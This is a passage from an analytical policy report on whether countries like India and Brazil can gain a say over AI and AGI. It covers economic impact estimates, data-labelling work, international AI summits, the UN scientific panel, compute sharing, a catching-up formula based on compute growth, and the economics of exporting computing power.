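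*The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) presents a fuller IMF model. The model assigns each group of countries a productivity gain based on exposure to AI, preparedness for it, and access to data and chips, then calculates the effects on trade, investment and income. It estimates that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. Exposure alone could produce a gap of about that size, since 60% of jobs in advanced economies are exposed to AI, compared with 26% in low-income countries.

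Part of the result follows from the model's assumptions. The model measures preparedness with the IMF's AI Preparedness Index, whose scores seem largely to reflect general wealth, so it will tend to show wealthy countries gaining more. The researchers also find that better preparedness and access would narrow the gap but probably not close it.

Low wages reduce the gains too. A $20 monthly subscription costs about 0.3% of average income in the United States and nearly 9% in India. An hour saved is also worth less money to an Indian employer. But a poor district with one doctor for thousands of people might gain more from a reliable medical assistant than a rich city with many doctors. Estimates based on existing jobs can miss this kind of benefit, because nobody in the district currently does the work the assistant would do.

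India faces a particular risk because its software industry employs more than five million people and sells much of their work abroad. AI agents that write code could make these workers more productive or let foreign customers need fewer of them. Microsoft notes that the number of software developers in the United States rose by 8.5% in 2025, but American companies could hire more developers at home while buying less software work from India.

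These models treat AI mainly as a tool that makes workers more productive. An AGI that could do most jobs by itself would shift income from workers to the mostly American owners of the chips and models. A Brazilian firm could still gain from cheap AI services, but Brazil's exposure and preparedness would then be poor guides to its share of the profits.

### The people who label the data

Some people in India and Brazil help make AI by labelling pictures, recording speech or rating a model's answers. Viana Braz, Tubaro and Casilli found in *Microwork in Brazil* (2023) that people doing such tasks on online platforms earned less than 600 reais a month on average for about 15 hours' work a week, or around nine reais (less than $2) an hour. Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* in 2023 that the Indian non-profit Karya paid at least $5 an hour, nearly 20 times the Indian minimum wage, and passed on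 further payments to workers when it resold their data.

Better pay hasn't given workers much say over the models. People who rate answers usually follow the developer's written instructions and may lose the work if they ignore them. When OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, it used ratings from about 40 contractors. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest national groups among the 19 surveyed. Yet the later OpenAI models that Tao and colleagues tested gave answers closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The comparison is only suggestive, because the models were different and the raters probably were too, but it fits the idea that the company's instructions and the mostly English training text matter more than where the raters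 live.

### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

A country can benefit from foreign AI by deciding what to use it for, as India has done with weather forecasting. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry texted about 38 million farmers forecasts of when the monsoon would arrive, up to four weeks ahead. The forecasts combined two models that were not built specifically for Indian farmers. One was Google's NeuralGCM, and the other came from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which Britain, Germany and other European countries fund.

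Farmers need to know when steady rain will begin, because seeds sown after a brief early shower may die in the dry days that follow. A weather model with low average errors across the globe can still be bad at predicting that date in central India. Researchers at the University of Chicago worked with the ministry to test several models against past monsoons and use the best ones to forecast local rainfall. In 2025 the forecasts correctly predicted a pause of about three weeks in the monsoon's advance.

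India could do this without training a frontier model because it had decades of rainfall records, a ministry with farmers' phone numbers, and researchers who could compare the models. Both models were also open enough for outsiders to test and adapt. With a closed forecasting service, the ministry would have had to accept whatever the company chose to predict.

### Has use brought influence?

Companies have changed their products to win Indian users. OpenAI launched its cheaper ChatGPT Go plan in India in August 2025, at 399 rupees a month, before offering it elsewhere. It also chose India for its first large cultural test, citing the country's importance as a market. Business Today's *Anthropic’s Claude AI is now built for India* reports that Anthropic now lets customers process data inside India, plans to hire more staff there, and is working with Karya to improve how Claude handles Indian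 languages.

These changes mean that a bank that must keep its records in India can now use Claude, and a student in Lucknow may get better answers in Hindi. But the changes mostly concern price, language and where the data go, and the companies can reverse them. Indian users had no say in what OpenAI or Anthropic trained next, how much risk to accept in testing it, or whether to release it.

Some companies ask users what they want. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer questioned Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages about their hopes and fears. Anthropic (2026) has since started a survey on how people think AI is changing their work. Such research could affect a model's design, but the company chooses the questions and decides what to do with the answers. The research also reaches only people who already use Claude, so it leaves out most Indians.

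Users have more power over AI companies when they can switch to another model. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* describes how DeepSeek's free, open-weight models spread in Africa and other places where access to AI had been limited. American companies that want those users have a reason to cut prices and make their models work better in local languages. Large buyers, such as the Indian government or Brazil's public health system, can bargain harder. They could make a contract depend on results in local languages, access for independent testers or a right to keep using a model. An individual can only cancel a subscription, and the 100 million Indians who use ChatGPT each week have no common way to negotiate with OpenAI.

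## International talks and who takes part

Governments can try to bargain collectively with AI companies, and since 2023 they have discussed AI at a series of summits and at the United Nations. Lists of attendees and signatories are good evidence of who took part, but they don't show who wrote the texts or whether any developer changed its plans because of them.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

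Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 to discuss the risks of frontier models, including people losing control of them. Some argued against inviting China. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said in a speech published by the UK government (2023) that every country represented, including China, had signed the summit's declaration.

On the second day, a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, India or Brazil, met with companies to discuss testing models before release. The same ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul in May 2024. India joined a separate statement by ministers there, but Brazil did not. Sixteen companies also made voluntary safety commitments in Seoul, none of them from Germany, India or Brazil.

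France held the next summit in Paris in February 2025, with India as co-chair, and widened the agenda to include sustainability, human rights and inclusion. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration. Britain objected that the text was unclear on global governance and did too little on national security, according to Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India. The American vice president wanted more attention to AI's opportunities and warned against excessive European regulation.

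The New Delhi summit in February 2026 was the first in the series held in a developing country. Delegations came from more than 100 countries, and the main subjects were access, skills and practical uses.

| Summit | Signatories | US | UK | Germany | India | Brazil | China | References to "AI safety" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 15 |
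| Seoul, 2024 (leaders) | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | 14 |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6 |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN farming fund | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |

The counts in the last column are from Singh and colleagues. Counting words is a crude measure, and the New Delhi text has a paragraph on "secure and trusted AI". But that paragraph doesn't mention loss of control or other extreme risks, so the change is in substance as well as vocabulary. The new wording suited both India, which wanted a summit about development, and the Trump administration, which disliked talk of safety.

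It also made the text easy to sign. Fortune (2026) found that the week had produced a lot of investment but few binding commitments. Switzerland will host the next summit in 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028 (The National, 2026).

### What New Delhi agreed on compute

One of the summit's seven working groups dealt with "democratizing AI resources", which includes chips. The final declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), never mentions compute. The word "voluntary" appears in it ten times, and no country promised to share chips. The signatories recognise that affordable access to "AI resources" is important, and they "take note" of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging that the charter exists without agreeing to it. Only 25 countries and organisations endorsed the charter, which is also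 voluntary.

The leaders who travelled to New Delhi did not change the substance of the summit's declaration. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft that officials circulated on 10 February, differs from the final text only in its grammar and in lacking the list of signatories. It was already a revised draft, so any real bargaining happened earlier, among officials.

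Companies promised a little more than governments did. Thirteen developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and India's Sarvam, agreed to publish anonymised data on how people use their models and to improve how they test them in underrepresented languages. These promises are voluntary too, but outsiders can check whether the companies publish the data.

### The UN's scientific panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus to create a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI governance. The panel, which can't make rules, reviews existing research and issues an annual report on AI's opportunities, risks and effects.

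The UN received more than 2,600 applications. After an independent review, Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 people, who serve as individuals and not for their governments. The table sorts them by UN regional group, using the nationalities listed in IISD (2026). It counts the United States with the Western group, as the UN does for elections.

| UN regional group | Panel members | Share of panel | Share of UN member states |
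|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 15 | 38% | 15% |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 25% | 28% |
| Africa | 8 | 20% | 28% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 10% | 17% |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 8% | 12% |

The Western group's share of panel seats is two and a half times its share of member states. Most panel members still come from elsewhere, whereas far fewer than half of frontier developers and their investors do. The United States, Germany and China have two members each, and Britain, India and Brazil one each. Nationality is only a rough guide to a member's outlook, because a Brazilian or Indian scientist may have trained or worked abroad.

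The General Assembly usually approves such appointments without a vote, but the United States asked for one. Its representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries that includes India and Brazil, regretted the vote and asked for a fair part in shaping AI governance.

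Each country has one vote in the General Assembly, so the United States was heavily outvoted despite having most of the world's AI compute. The defeat had little effect on it, though, because the panel has no power over any American company.

### Two days in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports lower figures from the co-chairs' remarks, with 2,200 participants from over 100 countries. By either count, far more countries took part than at Bletchley Park.

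The meeting produced no negotiated agreement, only a summary by its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs saw governments and others converging on four points: AI has great promise if countries build capacity as well as access; gaps in computing power, data and skills affect who can develop and govern it; human rights need protection, especially those of children; and nobody can govern AI alone. Hardly any government would object to these points, so they are a weak test of agreement.

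ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that in written submissions before the meeting, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Most UN member states have no frontier AI developer, so it makes sense that their governments would ask for skills and computers before rules for companies they don't host. The panel warned in its preliminary report, published a week before the meeting, that safeguards were not keeping up with AI's abilities.

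The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027. China has also launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries had signed up to by July, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). Developing countries may gain from two forums competing for them, but neither forum has both the United States and China as willing leaders.

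### A fund without money

Guterres has called for a Global Fund on AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries, with a target of $3 billion. In a speech published by the United Nations, he said this was less than 1% of one large technology company's yearly revenue. The four biggest American hyperscalers spend $3 billion on data centres and other assets about every 32 hours.

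An earlier UN report set an initial target of $1–3 billion for building AI capacity. According to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*, the report sorts countries into five tiers, from those with almost no AI capacity to those that develop AI. The money would help some countries move up from the bottom tier within two to four years. Governments and charities would contribute voluntarily.

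No donor appears to have pledged anything yet, and the record of a smaller UN fund is not encouraging. *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (Digital Cooperation Fund, 2026) reports total commitments of $8.6 million by March 2026, more than two years after the fund began, and that money must also cover digital identity systems and open-source software. Germany is the only one of the five countries among the fund's listed donors.

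If the full $3 billion arrived and all of it went on compute, it would buy about 97,000 H100-equivalents at the cost per chip of OpenAI's Abilene site. That is two-fifths of the computing power that trained GPT-6 Astra. Divided among fifty countries, it would be about 1,900 H100-equivalents each. A university system could do a lot with that many, but the fund is too small to build a frontier model. In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asked for commitments backed by financing and measurable progress.

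### Sharing compute the way CERN does

Countries could also share computers they already own. In 2023 a UN advisory body suggested an AI version of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, as a network spread across many countries. The usual model for such sharing is CERN's own computing grid.

The grid handles data from the Large Hadron Collider and links about 170 computing centres in some 40 countries. CERN stores the raw data, does the initial processing and sends copies to about a dozen large centres, including Karlsruhe in Germany, the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory in England and two American laboratories. Smaller centres, mostly at universities, simulate collisions and run physicists' analyses. India has smaller centres in Mumbai and Kolkata, and Brazil has them in São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro.

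A physicist in São Paulo logs in with a digital certificate and submits a job, and software sends it to a site that has the right data and idle processors. Each country buys and keeps its own machines. Funding agencies pledge capacity for the coming year, and a board compares the pledges with what the experiments need. All five countries compared here already take part, so such a scheme is politically manageable, at least in physics.

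The work also suits a grid unusually well. Each particle collision is a separate event, so computers in Kolkata and Karlsruhe can process different collisions without waiting for each other. Training a large model is different because the chips must combine their results after every step. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, that means moving 2 terabytes. Over a link of 100 gigabits per second, one transfer would take 160 seconds, while a whole training step inside a data centre usually takes seconds or tens of seconds.

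This obstacle is getting smaller. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers showed on small models that separate groups of chips can train a model well while exchanging results only about once every 500 steps. This would cut the delay in the example to about a third of a second per step. Anyone planning a grid needs to know whether the method works as well for the largest models.

The commercial obstacles look harder to remove. Physicists publish their results and nobody sells them, so a country loses nothing by processing another's data. An AI company wants to keep its model and training methods secret, and its customers want their data kept private. It can also make money from its chips and has no reason to commit them to outsiders' work. If ten countries trained a model together, they would have to agree on who owns it, who may sell it and who is responsible for the harm it does. A grid with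 Chinese members would also face American rules on remote access.

A shared computing grid makes more sense for public research that divides into separate jobs, such as testing a model on thousands of questions in Marathi or adapting many small models to local uses. India's idle GPUs could run such jobs for Brazilian universities. That would help both countries study and adapt AI, but neither would gain much influence over what OpenAI trains next.

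### What keeps countries out

Okolo and Raji review how countries of the "Global Majority" take part in AI governance. They use the term for countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania that have experienced economic marginalisation and racial categorisation. Their clearest example is the Council of Europe's AI convention, the first binding international treaty on AI. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate it, but by July 2025 none of the 16 signatories was a Global Majority country.

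Some trace poorer countries' limited role in international AI talks to problems that begin as early as primary school. In low- and middle-income countries, an estimated 70% of ten-year-olds can't read and understand a simple text. Only 27% of people in low-income countries are online, many advanced AI courses are in English, and skilled researchers often move abroad. Talks tend to take place in a few rich cities, and organisers often invite poorer countries only after others have drafted the text.

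The review draws on other people's data and doesn't measure how much each barrier matters. Poor schools limit the supply of experts over decades, but a lack of travel money and late invitations better explain why a country with trained diplomats misses a particular meeting. The barriers also differ greatly between countries in the group. India and Brazil have plenty of lawyers and AI researchers to send, while a Pacific island state may have one official for all digital policy.

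Okolo and Raji propose training for officials, regional centres in cities such as Nairobi, São Paulo and Jakarta, and money for travel and local research, perhaps raised through AI development bonds. They also want rotating leadership, regional working groups with the power to make decisions, and technical standards that work where internet connections are poor. Their proposal for an early role in drafting is probably the most valuable, because the New Delhi draft shows how little is left to change by the time leaders arrive. But none of the proposals would let a country make a developer comply.

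### Has India or Brazil changed a text?

India has the better case, because as host it chose the themes of the New Delhi summit, and 90 countries signed a text built around them. Singh and colleagues take this as proof that a developing country can set the terms of a major negotiation on technology. It is good evidence that India changed what was discussed, but weaker evidence that it changed anyone's views, because references to safety had already fallen by more than half at the Paris summit, and the United States welcomed that decline.

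Brazil also did best as a host. It chaired the BRICS group of large emerging economies in 2025, and the leaders' statement on AI from Rio de Janeiro, which China and India signed, put the UN at the centre of global AI governance. The United States, which isn't a BRICS member, opposed the UN's AI panel seven months later.

Developing countries have negotiated from a stronger position outside AI. In 2001, India, Brazil and other developing countries won a World Trade Organization declaration confirming that governments may override drug patents to protect public health. Indian companies were already selling cheap copies of HIV drugs, and Brazil had threatened to make its own, so rich countries knew that refusing would not keep the drugs out of reach. The nearest equivalent in AI is a good open-weight model, but India and Brazil depend on foreign developers for the strongest ones.

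Trade deals may matter more than summit declarations. An article in Tech Policy Press contrasts the New Delhi summit, which lacked concrete commitments, with recent trade deals that require changes to rules on digital services, data flows and trade secrets. One of these deals is between the United States and India. India could therefore lead a summit on wider access to AI while accepting trade terms that favour the American companies that own most of the technology.

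### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in December 2026. All five countries and China belong to the group. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit on 27–28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) lists four safeguards: humans stay in control and can intervene, developers disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts check how companies manage those risks, and the public benefits.

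This brings back much of the Bletchley agenda in a group that includes India and Brazil from the start. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them. Britain's main asset is the AI Security Institute, which plans to propose international technical standards. A country with little compute can still write tests that others adopt if it knows more about testing than they do.

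The G20 works by consensus, so the United States or China could block the compact. The British government is caught between an American administration that resists international regulation and increasingly grim warnings from the AI laboratories, according to a Politico report relayed by the Greek news site Enikos. Few people know what form the compact will take, and Britain will probably start with private talks. Burnham's government has also spoken of a "coalition of the willing", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Such a coalition could go ahead without American consent, but it would then leave out the government with the most direct authority over OpenAI and Anthropic.

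The companies themselves are willing to talk. Executives from both, and from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, came to Buckingham Palace on 4 December for the launch of principles under which developers and deployers share responsibility for foreseeable harms. Industry backs the principles, which are not meant to shape future regulation.

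## Whether fewer resources mean less say over AGI

Countries with little compute can speak at international talks, but no developer has to do what they ask. The debate over whether they could gain more influence without more compute is mostly theoretical. Those who think resources are decisive argue that a state can set rules for the chips in its territory, and that an early lead in AI may grow by itself. Others reply that costs fall quickly, that a large market can make up for a lack of chips, and that countries gain more from using AI than from building it.

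### Rules for the chips on a country's soil

A data centre is hard to move to another country, so the local government can inspect it, tax it or cut off its electricity. Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, see this as a possible source of influence for states that lack other means. The United States has authority over the developers, and the European Union over a market they want to sell to. A country with neither kind of authority could still require a developer to have its data and algorithms audited before starting a training run in a local data centre.

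The chips in a country determine what its government can demand of AI developers. In the 2023 census by Lehdonvirta and colleagues, India had one cloud region with chips suited to training, so its government could in principle set conditions on how developers train models there. Brazil's only region with AI chips offered the V100, a chip from 2017, so its government could set conditions on which finished models run there but had little control over training.

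The argument's main weakness is that developers can go elsewhere. Experts told the Oxford researchers that companies could usually send training jobs to American data centres without a significant loss of performance. If India required an audit and Texas did not, a developer would probably train in Texas. The chips that serve users are harder to move because distance adds delay, so hosting gives a country more say over how people use AI than over how companies build it. Developers would find it hardest to avoid the United States, which already has authority over most of them.

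In a 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips Robins and colleagues expect the countries that host new data centres to shape who controls AI, how people use it and what values it contains. Hosting alone is unlikely to give a country influence over all three. Brazil, for example, can close a foreign company's data centre, but it can't tell the company what values to train into its model.

### How far compute resembles oil

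Lehdonvirta also said in a 2025 New York Times article, reprinted by the NZ Herald, that countries that produce compute could gain outsized influence, as oil-producing countries have, because they control access to a critical resource. According to the article, American and Chinese companies run more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work.

The comparison with oil works better for countries that rent compute than for those that own chips. A country that loses its oil imports runs short within weeks or months, and a start-up that loses its cloud account stops work the same day. But a country that can no longer buy new chips can keep using the ones it has for years.

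Ownership also matters more for compute than for oil. Major oil producers gained much of their influence in the 1970s, as they took over fields that foreign companies had run. But a government that seized a foreign data centre would get chips that would be outdated within about five years, with no assured supply of replacements.

*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) draws on the history of oil to warn that the companies now selling governments "sovereign" clouds and models could end up defining what sovereignty means. A ministry could buy such a package and still depend on its supplier for every new chip.

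### A lead that may grow by itself

A company that uses its best model to write code and plan experiments can develop the next model faster. If that model is also better at research, the company that started ahead may extend its lead. Negele and colleagues think this makes the gap between developers more likely to widen than to close, even when rivals are only months behind.

The best evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic gave it access to internal data and staff for about 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

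The main measurement uses an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, mostly by people working with AI assistants.

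METR also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. In informal polls, staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. One person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

Evidence from outside Anthropic is less clear. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a speed-up on three of four measures of ability. It links the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump in otherwise steady progress. A government that can test only public models may therefore not notice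 that the leader is speeding up.

A faster leader keeps its advantage only if others can't copy its methods. Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that publishing the causes of the speed-up risked giving others a road map, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This suggests that Anthropic thinks rivals could copy at least some of its methods. Without the removed evidence, outsiders can't check METR's reasoning.

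Revenue can also widen a lead, because it pays for more compute. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. Even a small lag can greatly reduce a company's revenue. Negele and colleagues put the French developer Mistral 6–12 months behind the best models in 2025, when it expected revenue of $60 million for the year and OpenAI was already earning at a rate of $10 billion a year.

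### How long catching up would take

A simple formula converts a gap in compute into a gap in years. Suppose the leader has compute *C* and the follower has *C/R*. Both grow by a factor *g* each year, while better algorithms divide the compute needed for a given ability by *a* each year. After *t* years the follower has *Cgᵗ/R* and needs only *C/aᵗ* to reach the leader's present level. The two are equal when

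$$t = \frac{\ln R}{\ln g + \ln a}$$

OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly 70 times as many as Germany's JUPITER supercomputer has. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, as recent sales have, and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, the product of the two grows 70-fold in about 2.1 years (ln 70 / (ln 2.5 + ln 3) = 4.25 / (0.92 + 1.10)).

| Assumptions | *R* | *g* | *a* | Years to reach the leader's present level |
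|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 70 | 2.5 | 3 | 2.1 |
| Compute grows as fast as the world's total stock | 70 | 3.3 | 3 | 1.9 |
| Compute gap between the United States and India | 45 | 2.5 | 3 | 1.9 |
| Follower gets only part of the efficiency gain | 70 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| Follower's compute doesn't grow | 70 | 1 | 3 | 3.9 |

The size of the gap matters less than continued growth. The formula uses the gap's logarithm, so a gap ten times as large adds only about 1.1 years. Public machines do badly on continued growth. JUPITER's budget covers six years of operation. To keep up growth of 2.5 times a year, Germany would then have to replace it with a machine about 240 times as powerful.

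The leader also keeps improving, so if both improve at the same rate, the follower stays 2.1 years behind. A system that far behind may be good enough for a hospital that wants a reliable assistant, but it is much less useful to a government that wants a say in how the first AGI works, because the leader would have made those decisions two years earlier.

If the leader speeds up, the follower still reaches the leader's present level in 2.1 years, but later levels take longer. Suppose the leader improves *k* times as fast as the follower on the scale of METR's index, and that the index rises steadily with the logarithm of compute times efficiency. The follower's lag behind the level that the leader reaches *s* years from now is then

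$$\text{lag} = 2.1 + (k - 1)s$$

With *k* = 2, METR's central estimate, the lag would grow by a year every year and exceed five years by the end of the third year. By then, the lag would be three years with *k* = 1.3 and about eight years with *k* = 3. These figures assume that the follower gets none of the leader's new methods and no comparable help from AI, so they are closer to a worst case than a forecast.

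The starting case may be too pessimistic, because followers can learn from leaders. Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model used about 7 × 10²³ operations in pretraining. The largest American training runs had already passed 10²⁶, more than 140 times as many, so the formula predicts a lag of at least 2.5 years. But in early 2026 Sarvam reported that its model scored 79% on the science test GPQA Diamond, matching OpenAI's o1 from about a year and a half earlier. One test run by the developer itself isn't conclusive, but the formula does leave out followers' ability to use published methods and train on text written by stronger models. The best open-weight models, from better-funded Chinese developers, lag public closed models by only a few months.

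### Markets, suppliers and skills

Large markets may give governments influence that doesn't depend on compute. The European Commission's case against Anthropic and OpenAI will test whether this is true of regulation. Negele and colleagues suggest that governments could also bargain for access. On some projections, a single training run may cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, so American developers will need customers abroad. In return for access to its market, the EU could ask for guaranteed access to the best models or for a certain amount of compute.

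India would have less bargaining power than its number of users suggests. OpenAI's cheaper plan started at a little over $4 a month there, so a company would lose much less revenue by leaving India than by leaving Europe. But it would also lose many future customers, which matters more if it expects Indian incomes to rise.

Controlling a scarce input gives a country only limited influence. ASML's lithography machines use German optics from Zeiss, so both Germany and the Netherlands have some control over the supply of chips. But ASML depends on an American laser division, and American export rules cover many foreign products made with American technology. The Dutch government, under American pressure, blocked sales of the most advanced machines to China. So far, ASML's monopoly has done more to support American policy than to help Europe pursue a different one. India and Brazil supply nothing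 as hard to replace.

Skilled people are the other possible substitute for chips, since a small team can find a cheaper way to train a model. Germany and India have many AI researchers, but companies can hire them away. Negele and colleagues note that many of Germany's best researchers work in Silicon Valley or for foreign safety institutes. METR's findings are another reason for doubt, because if AI does more of the research, a country's researchers will count for less relative to its chips.

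### Why cheap power may not be enough

A country with cheap electricity could also try to gain income and influence by selling computing power abroad. Lokshin (2026) tests this idea in a World Bank working paper, *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, using the first formal model of trade in computing power. The model covers 85 countries, each of which can produce a limited amount of computing power from electricity, chips and data centre buildings.

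Buyers in the model compare delivered prices, which include two extra costs. One is delay over long connections, which the model treats as the loss of part of every shipment on the way. The other is a "sovereignty premium", a mark-up for buyers' distrust of the country where the chips are. Lokshin also corrects for energy subsidies, which can make a country look cheaper than it is.

Chips account for about 90% of the cost of a unit of compute, and their price is much the same everywhere, so production costs differ by only 12–20% between countries. Suppose an hour on a GPU costs $2.00 to produce in the United States and $1.70 in a country with cheap power. If German buyers treat legal and political risk as a 20% mark-up on the price, the cheaper country's compute effectively costs them $2.04, slightly more than compute from the United States.

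High borrowing costs can do the same damage. If a data centre operator pays ten percentage points more for capital than an American hyperscaler, each GPU-hour costs it about $0.29 more. That is roughly four times the range of electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producers. A government that wants to export compute might do better to reduce lenders' risk than to subsidise power.

The cheapest potential producer in the model is Kyrgyzstan, which has just 5 megawatts of data centre capacity and almost no foreign investment in data centres. Malaysia, India and Brazil attract the most such investment among developing economies, but their costs are average. According to the World Bank's *Reproducibility package for Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, distrust between developing-country producers and buyers in rich OECD countries eliminates nearly all exports to those buyers.

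Lokshin concludes that cheap power matters less than credibility, which includes enforceable data rules, stable regulation, dependable power contracts, access to finance and good relations with the buyers' governments. This result depends heavily on the size of the sovereignty premium, which is hard to measure. Costs in the model are so close that any premium above 20% would cancel every cost advantage. The Carnegie Endowment's paper is consistent with the broader point, since the American constraints it lists are grid capacity, permits and political opposition.

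Brazil has cheap, clean electricity, but its policy commitments are not very credible. Its tax break for data centres lapsed once before Congress restored it, and most of the relief ends within months. Brazilian buyers also now need American licences for advanced chips, a constraint the model leaves out because it uses a single world price for hardware. India's policy is more predictable, since it has promised foreign cloud firms a tax holiday until 2047. In either country, though, exporting compute would bring income and some jobs but no say in what foreign customers train.

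### Build or adopt

If building is so expensive and hosting brings so little control, poorer countries might do better to focus on using AI. Grigorian (2026) argues this on budgetary grounds in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, an article for the Center for Global Development. Many developing countries already have high public debt, and governments often poorly measure the full cost of AI industrial policy. These governments can still improve governance and create conditions for businesses to use AI productively.

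This criticism applies more to tax breaks than to the IndiaAI Mission, which has spent so little that it can hardly have strained India's budget. A tax break doesn't appear in the accounts as spending, and its cost depends on how many companies claim it. Brazil expected its data centre tax breaks in 2026 alone to cost the equivalent of more than a fifth of the budget for its multi-year AI plan.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason, according to Policy Magazine's *AI and the Global Majority*. He argues that people who predict AI will replace workers treat a job as a list of separate tasks, when the hardest parts to automate often lie between tasks. The gains therefore come slowly, as organisations learn to use the technology, and a poor country that races to build the largest model wastes money.

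Adopting AI is also urgent on this view. The World Bank warns that countries that adopt it late may lose chances to grow through exports and create good jobs. It also points out that no established institution redistributes income between countries on a large scale, as governments do within them. A country that falls behind therefore can't count on a share of other countries' gains.

The usual reply is that buyers still depend on their suppliers. TRENDS Group's *The Compute Hierarchy* draws on two ideas from political science. Structural power is the ability to set the framework within which others must act. Weaponised interdependence occurs when a state uses its control of a network's central points to watch others or cut them off. The American licence rule for Brazil is an example of weaponised interdependence, whatever its justification.

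Relying on foreign compute can be a nuisance even when nobody intends it as pressure. Qhala, a Kenyan start-up that builds a language model for African languages, rents its compute from data centres outside Africa. The NZ Herald reports that its employees cram their work into the morning, when the connection is faster because most American programmers are asleep.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. The case for adoption is stronger if the aim is to raise incomes over the next few years, since India's monsoon forecasts reached millions of farmers for far less than a frontier model costs. But adoption gives buyers a say over AGI only where they can refuse or switch suppliers. Narayanan's argument also weakens as AI approaches AGI, which could do both individual tasks and the work that connects them.

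A government can combine the two by spending most of its money on adoption and some on the ability to test, adapt and run open models. India's modest budget could pay for this, but not for developing frontier models.

### Who would decide

Several proposals would give other countries more say in decisions about AGI without requiring them to catch up first. The proposals differ most in who would make those decisions.

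| Proposal | Who would decide how AGI develops | Whose agreement it needs |
|---|---|---|
| European preparedness plan | Developers and their home governments, under more European pressure | EU institutions and member states |
| Joint project of middle powers | The governments that pay for it | Those governments and their chip suppliers |
| Open global investment | Shareholders, within the host government's rules | The host government and current owners |
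| Tax on AI use | Developers, as now | The taxing government, with help from cloud companies |

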